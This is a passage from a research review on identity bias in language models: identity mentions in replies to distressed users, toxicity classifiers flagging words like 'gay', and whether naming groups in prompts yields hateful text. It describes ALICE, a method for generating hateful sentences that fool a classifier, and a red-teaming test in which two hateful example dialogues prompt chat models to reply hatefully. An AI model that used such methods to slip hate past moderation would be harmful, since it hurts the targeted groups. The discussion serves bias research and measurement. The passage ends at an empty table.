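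The programming experiment supports the same interpretation. Once GPT-OSS-120B had written the user's nationality in its reasoning, the word was in its context at least twice. Copying alone should have made it more likely to appear again, but the share of texts with a reference to nationality dropped from 70 to 17 per cent. The remark to the straight user with the winter blues is even clearer evidence, because the model mentioned the identity only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

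The models could have learned this selection by relevance from their training text, where articles about mental health discuss discrimination against gay people and immigrants far more than they discuss being straight or White. Training text also tends to leave the default group unnamed. The later training of chat models could strengthen the pattern if the people who rate replies prefer those that acknowledge what a user has disclosed. Comparing the base and chat versions of one model on the same posts would help to separate these causes, but none of the three studies did this.

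Further tests could use posts in which the majority identity is relevant. A straight man might write that his friends keep insisting he is gay, or a White woman that her husband's Black family hasn't accepted her. If models mention identities when they are relevant, most of their replies to such posts should include "straight" or "White". If the replies still omit these words, the models have learned to mention identities based on the group rather than its relevance to the post.

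An identity can also affect a reply that never refers to it, and counting references would miss this effect. Haq and Saldías (2026), *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma-3-12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia for users who introduced themselves in one line. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail when the user wrote "I'm Black Male" than when the user wrote "I'm White Male". Nearly all the failures in the experiment were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only about 2 per cent were outright refusals. The other model they tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, refused nobody.

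None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025, and most of the models in the distress study are small. Stronger models might be better at recognizing when an identity matters or at constructing a plausible story about it, and the existing results give little basis for predicting which.

### When a mention is apt

There is a good case for mentioning a minority identity to someone in distress, because a counsellor who never raises it may overlook a real cause of the distress. *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women* (Anzani, Sacchi and Prunas, 2021) summarizes the theory of minority stress, which holds that people in marginalized groups face additional daily stress because of their status. Some of this stress comes from outside events such as discrimination, and some from identifying as a member of the group. The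 theory helps explain why LGBT people have worse mental health on average.

Clients can benefit when a therapist does raise their identity. Edwards, Dwanyen and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Here to Teach You How to Be Gay*, cite research that links therapy adapted to a client's culture with better results. Someone who opens a message about suicide with "I'm gay." also probably expects the listener to take it into account, and a reply that ignores it could seem careless. Both distress studies share a design weakness here, because putting the disclosure first makes it look important. But "I'm straight." got almost no response in the same position, so position alone doesn't explain the difference.

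However, a group average doesn't explain why one member is unhappy. A gay man may be depressed because he is in chronic pain, as one Counsel Chat writer said he was. When a model's reply adds rejection or shame to his account, it attributes experiences to him that he is better placed to judge, and it may draw attention away from the problem he wanted help with.

Edwards and colleagues heard this objection when they asked 35 LGBTQ+ people who had been in couple therapy how to adapt it to clients like them. The researchers had assumed that talking about identity would be welcome, but some participants described feeling reduced to their identity. The themes drawn from the discussions include both "understanding versus inflating identity" and "deepening discussions around identity", so the clients evidently didn't want therapists to avoid the subject. The group was small, 71 per cent White and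 mostly satisfied with the therapy, so the study can't establish how common either complaint is.

Well-meaning people make the same kind of assumption as the models. The term "compassionate othering" comes from Bauer, Wienke and Führer's *Compassionate Othering* (2024), a study in which 124 German medical students were asked to finish a story about a 22-year-old man with stomach pain. In one version he had fled to Germany a year earlier, and the other version gave no background. When the students decided that the pain was psychosomatic, they always blamed the refugee's pain on his flight and its consequences, but blamed the other man's on work, school or university. They portrayed the refugee warmly, and the medical students in their stories were twice as likely to be friendly towards him, but he received a diagnosis in only about half of the stories, compared with more than 80 per cent for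 the other man.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the students. One story opened with a man's escape from his country, a detail a writer would naturally use, and the other opening had no detail as significant. The students were also inventing a patient, whereas the models were replying to someone who had already explained what was wrong.

Experienced therapists show a milder form of the asymmetry. Anzani and colleagues played 135 Italian psychotherapists a recording of a woman describing panic attacks. The same actress voiced every version, and only the first phrase differed, where she introduced herself as heterosexual, lesbian or transgender. The therapists rated the relevance of various questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Questions about sexual identity, such as how it had been to discover it, averaged 3.34 for the heterosexual client, 4.11 for the lesbian client and 4.64 for the transgender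 client. The therapists rated ordinary clinical questions as more relevant than these for all three clients.

How a reply mentions a user's identity matters as much as whether it does. Someone who doesn't want a specialized helpline can easily ignore the suggestion. A question about whether being an immigrant has anything to do with the problem may be tiresome, and Anzani and colleagues count unprompted questions of this kind as subtle slights, but the person can say no. If the reply states that immigration is part of the problem, the person has to dispute it, and someone in crisis may be in no state to do that. By this standard, most of the references that Goel and colleagues found are fairly harmless. About one in nine of those on Reddit, and one in seven on SH-Detection, presented the identity as a cause.

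The researchers had to add the identities to other people's posts, so no user who had actually disclosed an identity could say whether the reply was insulting, useless or exactly right. Gay or immigrant users who read replies to their own messages could settle much of this disagreement, though they might well disagree among themselves.

### What a clinician's instructions changed

Goel and colleagues also ran every post with longer instructions, which they wrote with a clinician on their team. With these instructions, the models attributed distress to a minority identity in 0.3 per cent of replies to the Reddit posts, down from 1.9 per cent, and in 0.8 per cent of replies to the SH-Detection posts, down from 3.6 per cent. Between 93 and 100 per cent of replies included a crisis resource.

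The instructions, which never mention identity, tell the model to sort each post silently into one of three levels of concern. For a post at the crisis level, which covers any expression of suicidal thoughts, the reply has to stay under about 150 words. It should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress in one or two sentences, give the US emergency number (911) and suicide line (988), encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. It must not include general advice, coping exercises or teaching about mental health.

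The fall in attribution is therefore probably a side effect of shorter replies that follow a fixed plan. A model that has two sentences for the person's feelings has little room to speculate about their causes. The longer instructions may not have made the models better at judging when an identity matters, and they didn't always reduce attribution. In replies to the Reddit posts, MedGemma attributed distress to being disabled 1.4 per cent of the time with the simple instructions and 1.8 per cent with the longer ones, while the rate for Qwen3.5-9B fell only from 3.4 to 2.8 per cent.

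The longer instructions also reduced other references to identity. They name the general suicide line but no service for a particular group, so they probably eliminated many recommendations of the Trevor Project along with the unsupported explanations. For a suicidal person, a short reply with a number to call may be worth that loss. Such a reply would be poorly suited to a conversation about loneliness, where people often want to talk about their lives.

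Goel and colleagues suggest that a model should distinguish between acknowledging an identity, asking whether it matters and asserting that it does, but they haven't tested an instruction to do so. A fair test would add one sentence telling the model not to assume a cause the person hasn't mentioned, and to ask if it is unsure, while keeping replies at their usual length. If the models then named identity as a cause less often but recommended specialized services just as often, they would have kept the most useful references to identity and dropped those with the least support.

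## Toxicity classifiers that react to identity words

A toxicity classifier can give a harmless sentence a high toxicity score just because it contains a word such as "gay". If a language model repeats minority words more than majority words, such a classifier will give higher scores to text generated from prompts about minorities, even when the model writes nothing hostile. Jigsaw's researchers described this scoring error in their own early classifiers in 2017. Newer moderation tools still make it, but how often depends on the tool and the word.

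### How "gay" becomes a sign of abuse

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. Any word that is more common in the toxic comments helps it reproduce the labels. A very simple classifier shows the effect. It starts with the overall odds that a comment is toxic and multiplies them by one number for each word:

multiplier = (share of toxic comments with the word) / (share of harmless comments with the word)

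In the Wikipedia comments used by Dixon and colleagues, the odds of a comment being toxic were 0.106 before considering its words, and "gay" was 12.8 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. If the other words in "I am a gay man" are neutral, "gay" raises the odds to 1.36, a probability of 58 per cent, so the classifier would call the sentence toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

| Word | Multiplier | Probability of toxicity if all other words are neutral |
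|---|---|---|
| gay | 12.8 | 58% |
| homosexual | 5.9 | 38% |
| muslim | 2.2 | 19% |
| white | 1.3 | 12% |
| black | 1.2 | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.6 | 6% |

These figures are rough, because they come from rounded percentages.

Dixon and colleagues' classifier was a neural network that processes short runs of words, so it could have learned that "gay" is harmless in some phrases and abusive in others. But it had few examples to learn this from, since about 640 training comments contained "gay" and only about 270 of those were harmless.

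### Testing with templates

An ordinary test set hides the problem because it has the same imbalance as the training data. Dixon and colleagues therefore built 77,000 artificial sentences by inserting 51 identity terms into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. Since every term appears in the same templates, any difference in errors between terms must come from the terms themselves.

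They measured two kinds of error for each term. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic sentences that it misses. To summarize how much the false positive rate varies, they added up each term's distance from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

They did the same for false negatives. The original classifier's sum for false positives was 74.13. With 51 terms, a single classifier could not score above 51, so the published sums probably cover all ten training runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points.

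The chart of false positive rates seems to list terms from highest to lowest, starting with "queer", "bisexual", "transgender", "lesbian" and "gay". "Straight" and "white" are in the lower half. The high rate for "bisexual" is surprising because the word appeared in a smaller share of toxic comments than of comments overall. Only about 40 comments in the training data contained it, and the classifier may have treated it like other words for sexual orientation. If so, a word's frequency in the training data is not enough to predict whether a classifier will flag it.

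Both error rates depend on the threshold, so Dixon and colleagues also looked for a measure that doesn't. One such measure is the AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. Calculating it separately for each group can miss the bias completely. In their invented example, a classifier gives all comments with the word "short" higher scores, but the AUC within each group is still 0.93 for "tall", "average" and "short" alike. Mixing comments from one group with an equal number from the whole collection gives an AUC of 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", because harmless "short" comments now score higher than some toxic ones about other people.

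Gehman and colleagues cite Dixon's paper and Park and Fung's *One-step and Two-step Classification for Abusive Language Detection on Twitter* (2017) for the link between minority words and abuse. The second paper compares ways of sorting tweets into sexist, racist and neither, but does not test identity words. Park, Shin and Fung did test them in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018). They made 1,152 sentences by filling templates with pairs such as "man" and "woman", and found that a classifier trained on sexist tweets labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist.

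The equality difference for two groups of equal size is the gap between their false positive rates. Most of the classifiers trained on the sexist tweets had a gap of 25 to 37 percentage points, always with the higher rate for female words. Those trained on a larger and more systematic collection of abusive tweets had a gap of less than 5 points. The sexist tweets came from searches for terms such as "feminazi", so much of the abuse was about women, and there were too few harmless tweets about them to balance it.

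### Adding harmless examples

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected words. They took 4,620 samples from Wikipedia articles, enough to lower the toxic share of texts containing each word to the average for the whole collection. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They did not have to label the new text, and a check of 1,000 samples found 99.5 per cent of them harmless.

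The false positive sum fell 29 per cent, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of words rather than the extra data. The classifier remained about as accurate on ordinary comments, with an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960. The remedy is easy to apply, but more than two thirds of the measured variation remained.

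Park and colleagues instead added a copy of the training data with male and female words swapped. For one type of network, this cut the gap in false positive rates between genders from 25 to 4 points. However, its AUC on the template sentences rose only from 0.63 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing, so it was now almost equally unreliable for both genders. A small gap between groups is therefore a poor reason to trust a classifier unless its overall accuracy is also good.

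### African American English

Classifiers can also react to dialect. African American English is a set of varieties of English with their own grammar and pronunciation, spoken mostly by African Americans. Gehman and colleagues used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each text was to be in African American English, then correlated that estimate with the text's toxicity score from Perspective API. The correlation was 0.16 for the prompts and 0.21 for the human-written second halves of the sentences. It was between 0.12 and 0.15 for text that the models GPT-1, GPT-2 and CTRL wrote without a prompt.

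These correlations are small, but larger than the 0.10 correlation between minority words and the toxicity of a prompt. Gehman and colleagues treat them as confirmation of earlier research in which the classifier wrongly flagged this dialect. The correlations alone can't prove that, because nobody checked whether the high-scoring texts were rude. But if the earlier research is right, a model that continues a prompt in the same dialect will get a higher toxicity score even without naming any group.

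### How false flags imitate toxic output

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 2 per cent of texts with a minority word are toxic, as are 2 per cent of texts with a majority word, and that the classifier catches 80 per cent of the toxic texts in each group. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless texts with a minority word and 1 per cent of harmless texts with a majority word.

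| | Minority word | Majority word |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 2% × 80% = 1.6% | 2% × 80% = 1.6% |
| Harmless but flagged | 98% × 5% = 4.9% | 98% × 1% = 1.0% |
| **Measured toxicity** | **6.5%** | **2.6%** |
| True toxicity | 2% | 2% |

Texts with a minority word seem two and a half times as toxic as the others, although both groups are equally toxic. Three quarters of the flagged texts in the first group are harmless. Harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1, so even a false positive rate of 5 per cent produces more false flags than correct ones.

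Carry-over turns this error into an apparent effect of the prompt. Take the earlier rates for "gay", 11 per cent of continuations when the prompt contains the word and 1 per cent when it doesn't. If the classifier treats all other continuations like those with a majority word, measured toxicity is 3.0 per cent after prompts with "gay" and 2.6 per cent after the others. The false increase is the carry-over multiplied by the gap between the two measured rates:

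0.10 × (6.5 − 2.6) = 0.39 percentage points

Repeating "straight" from a prompt wouldn't raise the toxicity score, because the classifier doesn't overreact to that word as it does to "gay". A study could therefore conclude that prompts about gay people make the model more toxic when it had only measured the model repeating the word.

Some common ways of scoring enlarge the error. One is to count the prompts that lead to at least one flagged text among 25 continuations. If the continuations are independent, this gives 53 per cent of prompts with "gay" and 48 per cent of prompts without it. Another is to score the prompt and the continuation together. Every text in one condition then contains "gay", so the full gap of 3.9 points appears even if the model never repeats the word.

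### False flags in newer tools

The audit *Lost in Moderation* sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. It found that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and also missed much hate expressed without slurs. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. The evidence against Jigsaw's Perspective API is mixed, since the audit also cites an earlier test in which the tool sometimes flagged particular groups too often but showed no systematic bias against any of them.

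*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch, on sentences that GPT-4o wrote using 20 sensitive phrases from social media posts in a friendly or educational way. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest one, although Twitch's own rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

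Those figures are weak evidence about plain identity words, because the test had only 20 phrases and a few insults can decide the result. One phrase was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way", but another praised "strong independent bitches". In the same audit, AutoMod let through 98 per cent of the harmless sentences about minority groups from *ToxiGen*, as well as many hateful jokes that used ordinary group names. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the group names with slurs in 110 hateful posts that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. AutoMod seems to react mainly to slurs and swear words, so it probably wouldn't produce the false increase in the example above unless the repeated word was itself offensive.

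Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, used Perspective API to score HolisticBias, a set of about 472,000 template sentences built from the roughly 600 descriptors mentioned earlier. Average toxicity differed between descriptors, and words for race, ethnicity and body type often scored higher. A program, not a language model, filled in the templates, so the differences must come from the classifier and the words themselves, some of which, such as "drug-addicted", are far from neutral. Zhang and colleagues, however, read the differences as a sign that language models respond to the higher-scoring words with harmful text.

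Their results for two other collections suggest that the effect depends on the type of text. In 8,640 matched sentences that differed only in names or in words such as "my son" and "my daughter", they found no reliable difference in toxicity by race or gender. In a collection of Reddit comments, text about sexual minorities scored up to 0.125 higher than text about the majority. Many of those comments are openly hostile, so some of that difference probably reflects real toxicity. The matched sentences are the better test of false flags, but they contain no words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

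Many studies now use a language model to judge toxicity instead. Shukla and colleagues gave seven language models Twitch's rules and had them judge 10,000 comments. The models were generally better than AutoMod at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, but this comparison of overall performance doesn't show how often they wrongly flagged harmless identity mentions. Language models may make this error less often because they can use context, but they also learned from text in which some groups' names often appear next to abuse.

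### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API at the end of 2026 and won't help users move to another tool. In its notice, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone service of this kind.

Scores from Jigsaw's Perspective classifier were hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without numbering the versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and her colleagues (2023) rescored the original continuations from Gehman's study. GPT-3 had produced 25 continuations for each toxic prompt, and the average of the highest score per prompt fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for the same text. They also rescored 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models, and one model moved 11 places in the ranking. A newer model could therefore look less toxic than an older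 one just because someone scored it later.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the same rescoring moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, which nearly halved the number of toxic prompts. They consider benchmarks based on the tool irreproducible because nobody will be able to recover or verify a score after the shutdown. They have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference.

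The archive can't score new text, so anyone who repeats the GPT-2 experiment next year will need a different classifier, and the results won't be directly comparable with those from 2020. But the original continuations are public, so researchers can still count the identity words in them and score both sets of continuations with the new classifier.

None of the available replacements avoids the problem by design. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, let users write their own definition of harmful text, so two studies using the same model may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible,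 or open classifiers with fixed versions. They also want studies that use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

### Checking a toxicity result

The easiest way to check whether a classifier is reacting to identity words is to replace words such as "gay" and "straight" with the same neutral word in every continuation and score the texts again. If the difference in scores between the two kinds of prompt disappears, the classifier was probably reacting to the words. This check doesn't address the classifier's reactions to dialect. It can also remove real hostility, since "I hate all gay people" becomes something like "I hate all such people", which is no longer an attack on a particular group.

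Swapping words avoids some of this loss. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) swapped people's names in existing text to see whether toxicity and sentiment scores changed. For carry-over, one could score each continuation once with "gay" and once with "straight" and use the average. The continuations from both groups of prompts would then have the same mix of identity words, and any remaining difference in scores would have to come from the rest of the text. As with swapped prompts, someone has to remove sentences that no longer make sense.

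Human labels are better evidence if the raters don't know which prompt produced a text. In the worked example, 1,000 texts with a minority word include 65 flagged ones, of which 49 are harmless, and 935 unflagged ones, of which 4 are toxic. Labelling only the flagged texts would reveal the 49 false flags but miss the 4 unflagged toxic texts. Labelling 100 random texts would turn up about two toxic ones, too few to compare groups. It is more efficient to label most of the flagged texts and a sample of the rest, then weight the results to match the full set. The choice of raters also matters, since a study listed on Perspective API's research page found that raters' own identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled text about identity.

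With enough labels, a study can correct the measured rates. If m is the measured rate, s the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches and f its false positive rate, the true rate π follows from

m = πs + (1 − π)f, so π = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the minority word in the example, this gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), which is the correct 2 per cent. The study has to estimate s and f separately for each group, because using the majority word's false positive rate of 1 per cent here would give 7 per cent. When toxicity is rare, the result is also sensitive to small errors in f. Using 4 per cent instead of 5 would give 3.3 per cent. To estimate a 5 per cent false positive rate to within half a percentage point, the researchers would need about 7,300 labelled harmless texts.

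Error rates from templates may not apply to sampled continuations, which are longer and messier. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) moved from templates to real online comments and compared the whole distribution of scores for each group, so their results don't depend on one threshold. For GPT-2, the best test set would be a sample of its own continuations, labelled for toxicity by people and grouped by the identity words the continuations contain.

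## Whether naming a group in the prompt makes the output hateful

Naming a group in a prompt can make a model's output more hostile, but what the prompt says about the group matters far more. GPT-3 wrote toxic sentences about minority groups more than half the time after hateful examples, and at most a tenth of the time after neutral examples about the same groups. There is much less evidence that toxicity spreads because models repeat identity words. Based on the published GPT-2 figures, repetition would explain almost none of the variation in toxicity.

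### Two routes to a hostile sentence

The word "gay" in a prompt could make the output more toxic in two ways. The model could repeat the word and follow it with abuse, as Gehman and colleagues suggested. The model's learned associations with the word could also make the output more toxic even if the model doesn't repeat it.

Path analysis, a method from statistics, puts numbers on such routes. If all the relationships are straight lines and each quantity is measured in standard deviations, then

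total effect = direct effect + (prompt word → repeated word) × (repeated word → toxicity)

The correlations in the appendix by Gehman and colleagues give a rough value for the product on the right:

| Words | Prompt → continuation | Link with toxicity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority words | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| Majority words | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Profanity | 0.169 | 0.43 | 0.073 |

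Copied minority words would account for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation in toxicity, which is the square of the 0.013 correlation. Copied swear words would account for about thirty times as much, but still only half a per cent.

This calculation is an illustration, because the second column of numbers describes the human-written prompts. The correct input would be the link between repeated words and toxicity in GPT-2's continuations, with the prompt held constant, which could be stronger or weaker than 0.10. The published figure also includes false flags by the classifier and the effect of hostile subjects that tend to come with the word, both of which make the product too large. Finally, the formula treats a second "gay" as having the same effect everywhere, though it probably matters less in a wedding announcement than in a rant.

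The copying of minority words from the prompt is still unlikely to be a major explanation for toxic output. Even if repeated minority words predicted toxicity perfectly, the product of the two correlations would be at most 0.13, which corresponds to 1.7 per cent of the variation in toxicity.

The effect on the few prompts that contain a minority word could still be noticeable. If they make up 2 per cent of all prompts, a correlation of 0.013 means that their continuations score about 0.09 standard deviations higher on average. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.2, that is a rise of about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both the 2 per cent and the 0.2 are invented figures.

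An experiment could separate the routes by generating continuations normally and then again with the identity word blocked from the output. Any fall in hostility would be due to copying, and any hostility still above the level for a prompt that names no group would be due to the direct route. The block would have to cover plurals and synonyms, and people rather than a classifier would have to judge the texts. The studies below didn't run this test, but in some of them the model had so little opportunity to copy the word that the results mostly measure the direct route.

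### Jobs, reputations and blanks

Sheng and colleagues compared how GPT-2 portrays different groups named in its prompts. They measured regard, which is how a text portrays someone. Under their guidelines, "XYZ was fired" is negative because it suggests the person did something wrong, while "XYZ was laid off" is not. Three annotators labelled each of 360 generated texts, in which "XYZ" replaced the group so that the identity word couldn't influence them. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 500 GPT-2 continuations for each group and type of prompt.

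Prompts about reputation, such as "was known for", produced more negative text about Black people than White people, gay people than straight people, and men than women. Prompts about work gave the same result for race and sexual orientation, but produced more negative text about women than men, and "prostitute" was a frequent completion. The scores were published only as a bar chart, without exact figures for the gaps. The classifier labelled just under 80 per cent of 30 test texts correctly, so small gaps are unreliable.

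Text can show low regard for a group without being hateful. A sentence about a woman who worked as a prostitute attacks nobody, though a model that keeps producing such sentences is repeating a demeaning stereotype. The finding supports the claim that naming a group changes what GPT-2 writes, but it is weaker evidence that doing so makes GPT-2 write hate speech.

Ousidhoum, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Toxic Content in Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, looked for offensive content in English, French and Arabic models. They had the models fill in a missing word in cause-and-effect sentences that each named a social group, and used simple classifiers to judge the completions. They also examined how a model can produce offensive content in a harmless, unrelated context.

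Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, used a similar method with models such as BERT, which predict a missing word instead of continuing a text. A typical sentence was "The demisexual was hired as a ___". Because the model supplies only one word, any hostility must follow directly from the prompt, without the model first repeating the identity word.

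The study measured harm by looking up the added word in a dictionary of hurtful words and by scoring the whole sentence with Perspective API's measure of identity attacks. For the models in the published tables, the most likely completion was a hurtful word in 5 to 11 per cent of sentences, and Perspective API flagged 10 to 15 per cent. The highest rate for any single term was 87 per cent, for "demisexual" in BERT-large.

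That last figure is much too high. It matches 13 flagged sentences out of 15, but the researchers read those 13 and found that 4 were positive or neutral, which leaves 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent. False flags are likely because every scored sentence contained the identity term. The dictionary has a similar problem because it lists "homosexual" as a hurtful word.

In 2021, *HONEST*, by Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, tested male and female terms in six languages and found hurtful words in 4.3 per cent of completions. BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, produced a hurtful word in 3.5 per cent of completions for sentences containing male or female terms, compared with 11.4 per cent for those containing LGBTQIA+ terms. Some of this gap may come from the dictionary of hurtful words, but its direction is what one would expect if the model had learned abuse from Twitter.

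### Neutral and hateful lists about the same groups

*ToxiGen* provides the best evidence on how much the attitude of a prompt matters, because its prompts name the same groups in both neutral and hateful sentences. The researchers wanted examples of subtle hate for training classifiers, so they had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them after each kind of prompt:

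1. For each group, they collected 20 to 50 neutral sentences from blogs and news articles. They collected hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They added to both sets by having the model write more sentences and choosing the best by hand.
2. They drew five sentences at random from one set and arranged them as a list, with a hyphen before each.
3. They ended the prompt with another hyphen, and GPT-3 continued the list with a sentence of its own.

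One neutral list about Native Americans included a sentence about how long Indigenous people have lived in North America. Although half of the prompts were hateful, 98.2 per cent of GPT-3's sentences contained no slurs or swear words.

For 14,174 statements, the researchers replaced ordinary sampling with a method called ALICE, which looks for sentences that fool a toxicity classifier. It chooses tokens by a score that combines the language model and the classifier:

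score = 0.5 × log p(token, by the language model) + 0.5 × log p(wanted label, by the classifier)

The target label was the opposite of the prompt's attitude, so after a hateful list the method searched for sentences that the classifier labeled harmless.

Human annotators rated 8,960 of the statements for harmfulness:

| Prompt and result | Ordinary sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful list, toxic sentence | 57.9% | 66.9% |
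| Neutral list, non-toxic sentence | 90.0% | 93.2% |

With ordinary sampling, a hateful list led to a toxic sentence 58 per cent of the time. With a neutral list, toxic and ambiguous sentences together made up 10 per cent of the output, so the toxic share was lower than that. Both kinds of list name the group, so the gap of at least 48 percentage points must come from what the listed sentences say about it. In a separate set of 792 statements, annotators classed almost 95 per cent of the toxic ones as hate speech, so the toxicity ratings here do measure hatred of groups.

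A smaller test with 125 prompts gave an even wider gap for ordinary sampling, with GPT-3 matching the attitude of 67.7 per cent of the hateful lists and 95.2 per cent of the neutral ones. Disagreement between annotators couldn't produce such a large gap by itself, although toxicity is partly a matter of opinion and all three annotators agreed on only 55 per cent of the 792 statements.

The annotators also recorded whether each of the 792 statements mentioned the group in its prompt:

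| Group in the prompt | Ordinary sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 97% | 91% |
| Mexican people | 91% | 84% |
| Women | 90% | 97% |
| Muslims | 89% | 96% |
| Chinese people | 86% | 73% |
| Black people | 83% | 87% |
| People with mental disabilities | 78% | 84% |
| People with physical disabilities | 78% | 86% |
| Middle Eastern people | 77% | 81% |
| Native Americans | 73% | 96% |
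| Latinos | 72% | 100% |
| Asian people | 71% | 62% |
| Jewish people | 67% | 60% |
| **All groups** | **81%** | **84%** |

Each group has about 60 statements, divided between two methods, so many of the differences in this table could be chance. The overall rates are more informative. ALICE stopped GPT-3 from reusing most tokens in the prompt, yet the sentences generated with ALICE named the intended group slightly more often than those from ordinary sampling. Synonyms and plurals were presumably still possible. GPT-3 evidently stayed on the subject without having to copy the exact word, which is another reason not to treat copying as very important.

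*ToxiGen* can't show whether minority groups fare worse than majority groups, because the researchers deliberately left out whiteness, heterosexuality and being able-bodied, which they describe as "historically the agents of oppression". This was a reasonable choice, since they aimed to protect the usual targets of hate, but GPT-3 might have written just as many toxic sentences after hateful lists about White people, or far fewer. Every list also named a group, so the effect of naming a group at all is unknown.

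The method could easily be extended to answer both questions. It would need neutral and hateful lists about straight and White people that match the lists about gay and Black people in tone and length. It would also need neutral lists that are not about a social group.

### "We" and "they"

Prompts can also differ in attitude without containing any hatred. Starting a sentence with "we" presents the speaker as a member of the group, while starting it with "they" presents the group from outside. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared 2,000 sentences of these two kinds from each model. The odds that a sentence was negative were 2.85 times as high for "they" as for "we" in Pythia-70M, a very small base model, and 1.79 times as high in Pythia-410M.

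Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, repeated the comparison in Mandarin with ten Chinese models and 240 social groups. Some prompts used only a pronoun, and others had the form "As X, we are" or "As X, they are", where X was a group. The researchers collected 297,600 responses and fitted this equation to the toxicity scores:

toxicity = α + β₁ × (outgroup) + β₂ × (variety of vocabulary) + β₃ × (length) + error

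Outgroup is 1 for "they" and 0 for "we", so β₁ is the average difference in toxicity between the "they" and "we" texts. The "they" texts were more toxic for nearly every model, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. The same groups appear in both versions, so false flags caused by their names should mostly cancel out. An average gap of 0.02 could mean that all the "they" texts were slightly ruder, or that a few were very hostile and the rest were no different.

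The gap in positive and negative tone was also small for many models, with odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. If 10 per cent of "we" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 1.2 would mean 11.8 per cent of "they" sentences were negative. Models trained to follow instructions often had a smaller gap in tone than base models, but the gap in toxicity tended to remain.

The toxicity gap between "they" and "we" texts varied somewhat with the group named in the prompt. It was relatively large for nationality, region and gender, but reversed for sexual orientation, where "we" texts scored higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that some sensitive subjects are more tightly controlled. The models may instead have written about discrimination in the first person, which a classifier can mistake for abuse. Written Mandarin also has a separate form of "they" for all-female groups, and this form led to higher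 toxicity in several models, especially base models.

A similar gap appeared in real conversations with ChatGPT. In 4,079 Chinese exchanges, the chatbot's sentences were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they", while the users' own sentences showed no clear gap. But "they" in a conversation may refer to criminals in a story or a rival company, and the users chose the topics. Liu and colleagues rightly call this part of their work exploratory.

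Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, found the same pattern in English with GPT-2 and Llama models. They scored 75 matched pairs of continuations per model using a list of words rated for happiness. "We" continuations averaged 0.22 to 0.23 and "they" continuations 0.12 to 0.17. The text about outsiders was less positive, but it still used more positive words than negative ones and was not hostile on average.

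They also disrupted the connections inside each model that contributed most to this gap. Disrupting the top 1 per cent reduced their measure of the bias by 3 to 36 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for randomly chosen connections, but it also badly damaged the models' general language ability. By contrast, Niu and colleagues had switched off the heads most responsible for copying with little loss of other abilities. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different methods, but it suggests that removing a model's learned bias may be harder than reducing its copying.

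### Two hateful examples

Newer chat models can still copy hatred from their prompts, at least in some languages. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, gave six models a dialogue in which one person made a hateful statement, and had the model write the other person's reply. They then repeated the test after showing the model two example dialogues in which the reply was hateful. The table gives the percentage of hateful replies without and with these examples:

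| Model | English | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
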